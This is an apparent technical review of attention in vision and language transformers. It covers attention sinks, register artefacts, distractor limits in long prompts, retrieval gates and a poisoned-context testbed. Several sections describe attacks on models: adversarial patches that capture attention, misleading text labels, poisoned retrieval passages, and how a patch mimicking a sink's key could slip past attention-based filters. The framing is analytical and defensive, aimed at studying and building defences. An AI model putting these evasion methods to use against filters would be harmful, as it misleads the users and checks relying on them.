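Suppose token A has 60% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.05, while token B has 5% of the attention and a value vector of length 2. Then:

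A: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

B: 0.05 × 2 = 0.10

Token A gets 60% of the attention and token B gets 5%, but B contributes more than three times as much to the output. If B is the poisoned token, a filter that deletes the token with the highest weight removes A instead and makes the poisoning worse. Without A, the remaining weights grow from a total of 40% to 100%, which raises B's weight from 5% to 12.5% and its contribution from 0.10 to 0.25.

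The length of a contribution is a much better measure of influence than the attention weight alone, and it takes no extra runs of the model. It is still imperfect, because two contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and some directions may have no effect on later layers.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured both quantities in ten vision-language models as they answered questions about small objects at known locations in images. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention to the image were spread evenly over its tokens. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks, usually one to five per image. The table gives results for five of these models at the layer where the sinks were strongest.

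| Model | Sinks' share of attention to the image | Size of their contribution, relative to the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 120% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | 107% |

In the first three models, the sinks received much of the attention but contributed little. When Zhang and colleagues edited the sinks' keys so that the sinks no longer attracted attention, the models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Much of the freed attention went to the first token of the prompt. A model can lose its image sinks without harm, but not its first token, probably because the first token can absorb the surplus attention.

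The Gemma-4 models differ in that most of their layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, which doesn't reach back to the start of the prompt. Image tokens seem to substitute for the tokens at the start. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted into this stretch, between a third and a half of the attention in these layers moved to the text before the image. The substitute tokens have value vectors of normal size and dominate the output of their layers (a figure above 100% means that other contributions partly cancel theirs). Editing their keys changed the model's output considerably more, so the same attention pattern can be nearly irrelevant in one family of models and essential in another.

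Zhang and colleagues also tried spreading the sinks' attention over the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the attention on the right object by up to 2.6 times, but the model's accuracy didn't improve. So although the sinks received most of the attention to the image, this did not keep the model from getting the information it needed.

The sinks misled software that reads a model's attention from outside. Such software can help the model with small details by enlarging the region it attends to most and showing it that region again. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged region missed the object in 78% of cases when the software used the raw attention, and in 10% after it removed the sinks. A filter that uses attention to find poisoned segments relies on the same misleading values.

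### Artefacts in image transformers and registers

Some tokens in transformers that process only images also draw heavy attention, though they mostly come from dull parts of the picture, such as a plain background. Their vectors have an unusually large norm (length). *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) removes these large norms from the image tokens by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any part of the image. The large norms then appear in the registers instead.

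The original artefact tokens lose the details of their own patch but hold information about the whole image. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025) trained a simple classifier to name the subject of a picture from a single token of the model DINOv2. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time with an artefact token and 73.3% with a token from the centre of the image.

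Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register to a frozen model. In one version of the image model OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer seem to cause most of the artefacts. The method runs the model on a set of images and finds the neurons that are consistently most active where artefacts appear. It then appends one extra token, made of zeros, to each new image. During the forward pass, it copies the highest activation of each of these neurons to the extra token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else, so the artefact forms in the extra token instead of in the image.

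| Task | Model | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures (accuracy) | DINOv2 | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Labelling every pixel (overlap with the truth) | DINOv2 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Locating objects without labels (success rate) | DINOv2 | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Locating objects without labels (success rate) | OpenCLIP | 30.8% | 30.9% | not available |
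| Outlining the subject from attention (overlap) | OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 40.0 | not available |

The large gains are in tasks that use the model's attention or the features behind it to find objects, though OpenCLIP gained almost nothing on one of these tasks. Classification didn't improve. LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model, averaged 46.2 on eight tests both with and without the register. As with the image sinks, the artefacts had mainly caused problems for people who wanted to know which parts of an image the model attended to.

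Jiang and colleagues could safely move the artefacts to a register, but when they deleted them by setting the same neurons to zero without providing a register, OpenCLIP's performance on ImageNet fell by about 20%.

Jiang and colleagues also used the artefacts as a defence. An image model can mistake an apple for an iPod if someone sticks a label reading "iPod" on it. Because a token loses its local details when it becomes an artefact, they moved the artefacts onto the tokens that covered the written words. In about 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words on them, the attack success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Artefacts attract attention, so these tokens probably received more attention than before, even though they did less harm.

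This method works no better than covering the words with a patch of average colour, which reduced the attack's success rate to 7.6%. Both methods need separate text-recognition software to find the words, and both would erase a truthful label just as readily.

### Image patches designed to capture attention

Some heavily attended tokens are dangerous. An adversarial patch is a small pattern that an attacker adds to an image to make a model misread it. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) tested patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of a single image token, in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They assumed the attacker had full access to the model. They optimised some patches only to cause wrong answers, and others also to draw attention.

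| Model | Share of image covered | Accuracy without patch | Patch aimed at wrong answers | Patch also aimed at attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-50 (no attention) | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |

The patches that targeted attention were more effective, but ordinary patches caused most of the same damage. The ordinary patches may have drawn attention as a side effect or worked through their value vectors. The ResNet-50 result also shows that a tiny patch can seriously harm a model without attention, though in this position it harmed ResNet-50 less than it harmed the transformers.

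Experiments on DETR, a model that finds and labels objects, give better evidence that captured attention can cause the damage. Lovisotto and colleagues made some patches solely to draw attention in the first transformer layer. One such patch, covering less than 0.64% of the image, reduced one version's average precision from 54.4 to 2.1, while a patch optimised for wrong answers reduced it only to 31.8. The researchers excluded detections that mostly overlapped with the patch from the scoring, so the model was missing objects elsewhere in the image.

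The effect was much weaker in a smaller version of DETR, where the attention-only patch reduced precision from 53.0 to 29.5. A smaller attention-only patch was no more harmful than an ordinary one. Capturing attention is therefore enough to disable some detectors, but its effect depends on the model.

*DRIFT* (2026) measures the same effect in π₀, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The patch covered 3.5% of the image tokens. The share of image attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction that went to this area rose from 1.7% without the patch to 28–33% in the first three steps of a failed attempt, in which the gripper closed before it got near the bowl. These figures are averages over all heads and layers in one attempt, and they don't show whether the shift in attention caused the failure.

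### Defences against patches

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't use attention. Before the first attention layer, a filter compares each image token with the average token at the same position in clean images. It picks the two to eight tokens per image that differ most and distorts them with randomly chosen transformations. The model's weights stay the same.

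Patches of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image, reduced ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the filter restored it to 78.8%. On clean images, the filter lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, with patches designed to resemble clean tokens and survive the transformations. They report that it lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean level.

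These results need independent confirmation, because the paper's tables contain errors. The figures for attacks with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different attack with a single patch, and one accuracy is listed as 100.3%. The paper also reports 76.1% accuracy against four patches, whereas a new architecture built for multiple patches, presented in *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), kept only 46.3% against four patches that each covered 1% of the image. However, the two tests used different attacks.

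Certified defences offer a stronger guarantee than defences tested only against known patches. *CertMask* (2025) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of images for which a procedure can verify that no patch within the stated limits would change the prediction. Even an attacker who knows the defence can't lower this figure without exceeding those limits. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list an earlier certified method, PatchCleanser, at 62.1% for patches covering 2% of the image. They rank it below their own 78.8%, but the two figures are hardly comparable because theirs is a success rate against known patches.

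*Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes a defence for robots that changes the model's internal representations while it runs, without altering the weights or the camera image. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) corrects the model's attention through further training, so its method can't be used on a frozen model. The paper also warns that defences that clean the input can give a false sense of security unless someone tests them with adaptive attacks.

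### What a filter that reads attention must tell apart

A token that draws heavy attention may be a sink, evidence for the right answer, or part of a planted segment. A filter should remove only the planted tokens, but a cut-off on attention weight can't distinguish them from the others. In the three models where Zhang and colleagues found no strong sinks, 25% to 86% of the tokens above their threshold, set at 100 times the attention each token would receive if it were shared equally, lay on the object the user asked about. A filter that masked every token above that threshold would have hidden the object.

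Multiplying the attention weight by the norm of the value vector helps with attention sinks in models like Qwen3-VL, but not in Gemma-4. This product can't distinguish good evidence from forged evidence, since both should contribute a lot to the output.

Another way to tell sinks from real evidence is to change the question and see which tokens still draw heavy attention. Attention to real evidence should depend on what the user asks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the specific question with a generic one, the sets of sinks before and after overlapped by 73% to 92%. But a patch designed to attract every query would also keep drawing attention, so it would look like a sink.

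Zhang and colleagues' most accurate test for sinks uses the direction of a token's key. In all seven models with strong sinks, the image sinks' keys pointed roughly the same way as the key of the main text sink at the start of the prompt, which separated them almost perfectly from other image tokens. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention to the image, showing that the direction is enough to capture attention. They studied ordinary images, not attacks, but an attacker who could produce such a key with a patch might draw attention to the patch while making it look like a harmless sink.

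A cautious filter would therefore leave the known sinks in place, including the first token, and treat heavy attention elsewhere only as a reason to check further. It could then run the leave-one-out test on each segment that draws such attention, but it would still need other evidence, such as a second source, to decide whether an influential segment is false. Filters for retrieved text have the same problem, including one that discards passages to even out the attention between them.

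## Many similar distractors in a long prompt

Attention sinks draw heavy attention whatever the user asks, but enough ordinary text can also draw attention away from the evidence. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" among many others that give the codes of lakes, hills and bridges, and the user asks for the river's code. Each of the other sentences has some chance of matching the question better than the right one in the model's scoring. Ghaffari and colleagues treat the problem as a contest between the evidence and the best-matching distractor.

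### The highest of many scores

Adding more distractors of the same kind doesn't change their average score, but it raises the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 100 is about 2.5 on average and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. Evidence with a score of 3 therefore usually scores higher than all of 100 distractors, but with 1,000, at least one distractor usually scores higher than the evidence.

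Ghaffari and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a single attention calculation, with three main assumptions:

- One segment contains the evidence, and its score is never above γ.
- The N distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- When the evidence's attention weight is below a threshold ρ, the model answers correctly with probability at most a₀, the base accuracy. This could be the accuracy of guessing.

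Let τ be the temperature, a number that divides all scores before the softmax (a lower temperature concentrates the weights more). Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then:

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^N

where b = γ + τ · ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

The proof needs only one strong distractor. If a distractor's score is at least b, the evidence can have a weight of at most ρ, and the other distractors only lower that weight. When ρ is one half, b equals γ, and this step means only that a segment can't have more than half the weight if another ties with it. Each distractor scores below b with probability Φ(b/σ). Because the scores are independent, all N are below b with probability Φ(b/σ)^N. Accuracy can exceed a₀ only when all N are below b, and in that case it is at most 1.

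With an evidence score of 3, σ = 1, τ = 1, ρ = ½ and a₀ = 0, we get b = 3 and Φ(3) = 0.99865, so each distractor has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the evidence's score. These chances add up across distractors as follows.

| Distractors | Average highest score | Upper limit on accuracy | Typical weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 97% | 38% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 87% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 26% | 1% |

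For the limit to stay at 90%, the evidence needs a score of 3.1 against 100 distractors, 3.7 against 1,000 and 5.2 against a million. The required score grows roughly like σ√(2 ln N), because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives the height that about one score in N reaches. The growth is slow but never stops, so if the evidence's score stays fixed, the limit eventually falls to the base accuracy.

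The last column of the table shows that the bound is very loose. The proof uses only the highest-scoring distractor, whereas the softmax adds up all of them. With these values, the evidence contributes e³ ≈ 20 to the sum and each distractor about 1.65 on average, so against 100 distractors the evidence typically has 20 / (20 + 165) = 11% of the weight. That is far below the threshold of one half, so accuracy in this model would be close to zero, although the theorem's upper bound is 87%.

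With N distractors, the evidence needs a score of about ln N + 0.5 to keep half of the attention weight. That is 5.1 for 100 distractors, 7.4 for 1,000 and 14.3 for a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same log N rate for independent scores, and *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives it for the worst case, in which many distractors nearly tie with the evidence. So a margin that grows like √log N is necessary but not enough, at least if the model doesn't also sharpen its attention as the prompt gets longer.

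Real distractors are also not independent, since a long prompt may repeat the same paragraph many times. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) models this by grouping distractors into clusters whose scores share a common part. In the extreme case, 1,000 distractors might be 100 sentences repeated ten times each, with identical scores for each copy. Only 100 distinct scores could then exceed the evidence's score, so the theorem's limit would be 87% instead of 26%. All 1,000 distractors would still add to the softmax sum.

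Ghaffari and colleagues therefore distinguish the length of a prompt from its effective distractor count, the number of distractors with a real chance of scoring near the evidence. In the example of the river's code, a thousand sentences about the weather may add almost nothing to this count. The distinction makes the theorem more plausible but also harder to test. The researchers never measure the effective count directly, and if we infer it from a model's mistakes, we can make the theorem fit almost any result.

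### What a gate gains and what it loses

One way to lower the count is a retrieve-then-reason gate. A search step picks the passages that best match the question, and the model answers from those alone. If the gate keeps K distractors, K replaces N in the theorem. But the search can also miss the evidence, and Ghaffari and colleagues write η for the probability that it does. They give this bound:

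accuracy ≤ η + a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^K

They describe η as a penalty, yet in this formula a higher η, meaning a worse gate, raises the limit on accuracy. With K = 20, η = 0.05 and the other values as before, the limit is 0.05 + 0.973 = 1.023, or 102%. The inequality is true, but only because it allows for the model being right every time the gate loses the evidence.

The theorem's third assumption leads to a more useful bound. If the gate has removed the evidence, the evidence's attention weight is zero, so accuracy is at most a₀. Taking η as the actual miss rate, and weighting the two cases by how often they occur, gives:

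accuracy ≤ (1 − η) · [a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^K] + η · a₀

When the base accuracy is zero, the limit is (1 − η) · Φ(b/σ)^K, so a larger η now lowers it. For K = 20 and η = 0.05, the limit is 0.95 × 0.973, or about 92%, compared with 26% for 1,000 distractors without a gate. A gate helps much less with only 100 distractors, where the ungated limit is already 87%. There, a gate that missed the evidence more than about 10% of the time would lower the limit.

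Both versions assume that the distractors left after the gate are no stronger than randomly chosen ones. That is unlikely, because a gate keeps passages that resemble the question, and these tend to be the strongest distractors. If a gate ranked passages exactly as the model's attention does, the top 20 of 1,000 distractors would include the highest-scoring one, and the limit would stay at 26%. A gate helps only if it rejects some of the distractors that would have misled the model.

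### Drops, plateaus and ambiguous questions

In their main test of the theorem, Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to find one fact among N sentences, mostly from a novel. They also inserted several decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. With 10 trials per condition, accuracy was 100% at N = 100 and 80% at 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer came from a decoy, as expected if distractors were competing with the evidence.

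The plateau is harder to explain. Fitted to these four points, the theorem's formula gives accuracies of 93%, 85%, 81% and 78%, with a base accuracy of 77.7%. The base accuracy is supposed to be the model's accuracy when the evidence gets too little attention, but a model choosing at random between the true value and several decoys would do far worse. More likely, the decoys draw attention away from the evidence and the novel's sentences hardly do. If the number of decoys stayed the same, the effective distractor count did too, which would explain why accuracy stopped falling.

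That would not explain the drop between 100 and 300 sentences, but the drop amounts to only two wrong answers. Overall, the model was right in 34 of 40 trials, or 85%. A model with a constant accuracy of 85% would get ten out of ten about one time in five.

A second experiment kept the prompt length at about 20,000 tokens and changed the kind of distractor. Each prompt had 300 short records about fictional characters, and a typical question was "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The table shows the accuracy of two of the three models.

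| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| Castles of people with different names, in the same format | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same format, and people with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Records in the same format did the most harm, more than records with similar names. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest this is because a first name is still a useful cue when surnames match. But the records in the third row differ in both names, so they should be at least as easy to tell apart. The difference may be due to chance. Claude made four mistakes in 36 answers in the third row and none in 32 in the fourth, while GPT-4.1 made two mistakes in the third row and one in the fourth, out of 60 answers each. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed, and the third model,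 Gemma 3, rejected 96% of its prompts.

GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when its answer was wrong. This doesn't fit the theorem's explanation well, since the model had evidently found the record.

Ghaffari and colleagues also measured attention in two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They added up the attention on each distractor sentence, took the logarithm and standardised the results. These scores did not follow a normal distribution. In Llama, the highest score averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 for 20, 50 and 100 distractors. These averages are close to √(2 ln N), where N is the number of distractors, which gives 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04.

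This match is partly a coincidence, because √(2 ln N) is accurate only for very large N. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of 20, 50 and 100 would average 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51. The highest scores in Llama were about a fifth larger than that, though they grew at nearly the predicted rate. In Gemma, the highest score jumped to 4.18 at 50 distractors and fell back to 3.02 at 100, which no version of the formula predicts.

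Gemma found the code every time among up to 400 sentences of generic filler. It failed only when Ghaffari and colleagues added decoys with the same wording as the evidence but a different number. They used 50 distractors in total, varied how many were decoys, and ran 15 trials for each number of decoys.

| Decoys with identical wording | Accuracy | Accuracy of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
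| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues take this as support for the effective distractor count. However, if two sentences give different secret codes in the same words, the question no longer has one right answer. The model's accuracy is close to that of a reader who understood everything and picked a code at random, which is shown in the last column. We would therefore expect the steep early fall even without any failure of attention.

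### Length or competition?

Research on irrelevant context began with short prompts. Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that one irrelevant sentence could disrupt a model's reasoning. Tests grew longer as prompts did. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a 2025 report on 18 models, found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. These tests usually added length and competing content at the same time.

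In 2025, Du and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from that of distractors. They hid all the distracting tokens from the model's attention but left the relevant tokens at their original positions, as if the text between them were still there. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length alone hurts performance.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes this conclusion with tests on small open models. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a secret code among 32,000 tokens, hiding neutral filler from the model lowered its accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Hiding the text creates long gaps between positions that were absent from the model's training, and these gaps probably cause the drop. This undermines the hidden-text test as a measure of the effect of length, but it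 doesn't show that length is always harmless. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to about 36%.

Liu also tested competing statements written in the same format as the evidence. When these statements were about other things, the five models were still right 97% to 100% of the time in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. When at least one statement gave a different code for the same thing, accuracy fell to between 25% and 52%. These questions, like those with Ghaffari and colleagues' decoys, have no single right answer, so much of the drop comes from the task itself.

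The same problem affects Liu's main finding about attention. Over about 126,000 trials, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far each model's confidence in the right answer fell, while length explained at most 8%. But a contradictory statement both draws attention and makes the answer ambiguous, so attention and the fall in confidence would be correlated even if attention were not the cause. In prompts without a contradiction, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu did not test the effect of changing the attention, and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

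The theorem does get some support from Qwen2.5-1.5B, where confidence in the answer hardly fell until attention on the evidence had dropped to about 35%, and then fell steeply. Ghaffari and colleagues assume a similar threshold.

A cleaner test uses distractors that leave the question answerable. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) mixed one passage containing the answer with about 128,000 tokens of other text. Some of it was easy to ignore, such as a repeated sentence about green grass. The rest were hard distractors, Wikipedia passages on the question's subject that didn't contain the answer. The researchers kept the length fixed and raised the share of hard distractors. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss of accuracy.

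They explain the early drop by the sum in the softmax, not by the highest score. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that find relevant passages, hard distractors scored about 2 to 3 points below the right passage and easy ones about 7 to 10 below. The average gap between the two kinds was 5.83 points, which gives a hard token about e^5.83 ≈ 340 times the weight of an easy one. If p is the share of hard distractors, and distractors dominate the sum, then:

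attention on the right passage ≈ (attention when p = 0) / (1 + 339p)

The right passage has about 3% of its original attention at p = 10% and 0.3% at 100%, so almost all of the loss comes at the beginning. The formula explains the shape of the curve but not the height of the plateau. Between 10% and 100%, accuracy falls only a little further even though attention falls another tenfold, so the models must be able to answer many questions with very little attention on the right passage, or from memory.

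Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of distractors in Llama by lowering the softmax temperature to 0.9, which gives the highest-scoring tokens more of the weight. Accuracy fell, whatever the share of hard distractors. They think this is because the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1.

### Gates tested on long prompts

Because the drop comes early, a gate that removes most of the hard distractors may recover little accuracy. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of removal by shortening two sets of 131,000-token prompts. They removed only hard distractors from the set that was 80% hard distractors, and only random passages from the set that was 80% random passages. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both sets until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the text.

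Shortening the prompt therefore helped even when the hard distractors stayed in it, which seems to conflict with Liu's finding that added length does little harm. Both findings may be right, because Liu used meaningless or repeated filler in prompts of at most 32,000 tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues removed real passages from much longer prompts.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested a gate on prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered 100 questions that each required two supporting passages. The gate used BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, to keep 16 passages. The researchers counted it as successful only if it kept both supporting passages.

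| Prompt length (tokens) | Passages | Accuracy with all passages | Gate kept both supporting passages | Accuracy with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 29 | 66% | 94% | 64% |
| 32,000 | 232 | 65% | 92% | 65% |
| 128,000 | 930 | 59% | 86% | 64% |
| 256,000 | 1,857 | 59% | 82% | 58% |
| 512,000 | 3,711 | 57% | 79% | 59% |

Without a gate, accuracy was stable up to 32,000 tokens and then fell by eight points. That is a small drop for a 16-fold increase in the number of passages, which suggests that most of the added passages were weak distractors.

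At 512,000 tokens, the gate gained nine correct answers and lost seven. On the 79 questions for which it kept both supporting passages, the model answered 56 correctly, compared with 47 when it read everything. On the other 21, where the gate dropped at least one supporting passage, the model answered 3 correctly instead of 10. Losses like these are why η has to enter the bound as a penalty. The base accuracy also isn't exactly zero, since the model answered three questions correctly without all the evidence.

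Keeping more passages reduced the losses. When the gate kept 192 passages, they included both supporting ones for 93% of the questions, and accuracy rose to 64%, seven points higher than with the full prompt. The 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from 0 to 14 points, so the gain is uncertain. But the gated prompt was about 25,000 tokens long, a twentieth of the original, so the gate may be worth using to cut costs even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

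*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows what a gate could achieve if it never lost the evidence. One of the tests, BABILong, hides simple facts about people and objects in the text of novels. Arjmandi used the test's known structure to keep every fact while removing enough other text to cut the prompt to a quarter of its length. For comparison, Arjmandi made a second version by cutting out the middle of the prompt, regardless of its content.

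| Model | Full prompt | A quarter, all facts kept | A quarter, middle cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 95% | 31% |

Removing distractors helped the two weaker models but made no clear difference to the stronger ones. Arjmandi writes that both stronger models were already at their ceiling. Opus's ceiling was only 73%, so something other than the removed text must have caused its remaining mistakes. Cutting out the middle hurt every model badly because it usually removed some of the facts. For a strong model, a gate that removes evidence can therefore do far more harm than the distractors.

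### Models of 2026

Models still differ greatly in how well they handle long prompts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to 1 million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the average decline occurred because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long for a model.

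Finding specific passages was among the skills that declined most. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt stayed at 98. Length alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since the prompts were equally long. The difference fits the idea that performance depends on how many parts of the prompt could be mistaken for the answer.

The difficulty of the question also matters. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models did well on several basic tasks with 128,000 tokens of context, but their performance collapsed as the tasks became harder.

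The retrieval test in *ATLAS* comes from MRCR, which is close to the situation in the theorem. A long conversation contains eight identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives these scores for the second version of the test:

| Length of the conversation (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
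|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long prompts. The result shows that accuracy need not collapse as a prompt grows to a million tokens. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which predicts a collapse only if the evidence's margin stays fixed while the number of real competitors grows. In this test, each reply has only seven direct competitors, however long the conversation is. A prompt with hundreds of near-identical records, such as a year of invoices from one supplier, would be a harder test.

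## A few bad passages among good ones

Search results can contain false or offensive passages even when nobody planted them to mislead a model. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test for this situation, the Poisoned Context Testbed. They also adapted a rule from research on animal learning to predict how much a few bad passages affect a model's output, and trained models to ignore such passages.

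### The Poisoned Context Testbed

The testbed contains 7,607 questions and 45,385 passages, with four kinds of bad content.

| Kind of bad content | Questions | Passages, good and bad | Source of the bad passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 1,470 | 14,700 | Census records with invented names |
| Fake news | 1,964 | 9,820 | Statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and advertisements for invented companies |
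| False statements | 3,398 | 16,990 | A dataset of deliberately altered facts |
| Hate speech | 775 | 3,875 | Comments from YouTube and Reddit |

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers and supplied the good passages. Three annotators checked 100 examples of each kind. In a typical example, the question is which position the American football player D'Qwell Jackson plays. Two passages say he is a goaltender, and three give correct facts, including that he was a linebacker. For longer prompts, Wang and colleagues repeated passages under different source names or reworded them.

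GPT-4o also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning agreement with the reference answer, and cleanliness, meaning absence of the bad content. The paper reports these scores on a scale up to 100 and calls their average response quality. A model that doesn't know the answer can still score well on this average, because cleanliness only requires leaving out the bad content. On the fake-news questions, Qwen2-1.5B scored 64.7 with no passages and 57.0 with three good and two bad ones, although the passages brought its answers closer to the reference.

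### One bad passage in twenty

Wang and colleagues then gave the models 20 passages per question and varied the share of bad ones. The table shows response quality for three small open models.

| Model | No bad passages | 5% bad | 10% bad | 50% bad | 95% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

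A single bad passage caused nearly half of Qwen2's total loss and almost all of Llama's. Wang and colleagues report that one piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages lowered GPT-4o's score by 23%.

They found a less clear pattern when models had to write a program using blocks of code, some of which had bugs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 100% to 83% when 10% of the blocks were faulty. It also fell from 65% with half the blocks faulty to 38% with 95% faulty, although Wang and colleagues write that performance stabilises once errors dominate.

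### A rule from animal learning

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their rule in 1972 to describe how animals learn that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as an electric shock. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give it as:

ΔV = αβ(λ − total V)

V is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is its change in one trial. Total V is the sum of V over all the cues present, and λ is the most associative strength that the outcome can support. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome.

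Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.3. A tone the animal has never heard gains 0.3 in strength when a shock follows it. But if a light with a strength of 0.9 comes on with the tone, the gap below λ is only 0.1 and the tone gains 0.03. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and it occurs in real rats. Once one cue predicts the shock, they learn very little about a second cue added to it.

In the adaptation by Wang and colleagues, Vᵢ is the probability that the model bases its output on content of kind i. These probabilities add up to 1, and λ is also 1. A factor γ sets how strongly the other kinds of content count against kind i. The rule becomes:

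ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(1 − Vᵢ − γ(1 − Vᵢ)) = αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ)

The paper makes an algebra mistake by dividing by 1 − γ instead of multiplying by it. The mistake doesn't affect the fitted curves if the regression estimates the whole coefficient of (1 − Vᵢ) as a single constant, c.

If c is 0.2 and the context contains only good passages, adding one bad passage raises the bad content's share of the output from 0 to 20%. A second adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 points, for a total of 36%, and a third brings it to about 49%. The first bad passage therefore has the largest effect. If it is one of twenty, it makes up 5% of the passages but accounts for 20% of the output.

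To test the rule, Wang and colleagues had models read twenty advertisements for two car-rental companies and state the probability of choosing each company. They fitted the rule's constants to some of the answers and predicted the rest of the curve. The predictions closely matched the answers of three models.

### Description or explanation?

The close match shows that the curve rises steeply and then levels off, but it is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because many other processes produce the same shape and the constants were fitted to the models' answers. Wang and colleagues also found that γ changes with the number of passages, so the rule can't predict the curve for a prompt with a different number of passages without refitting.

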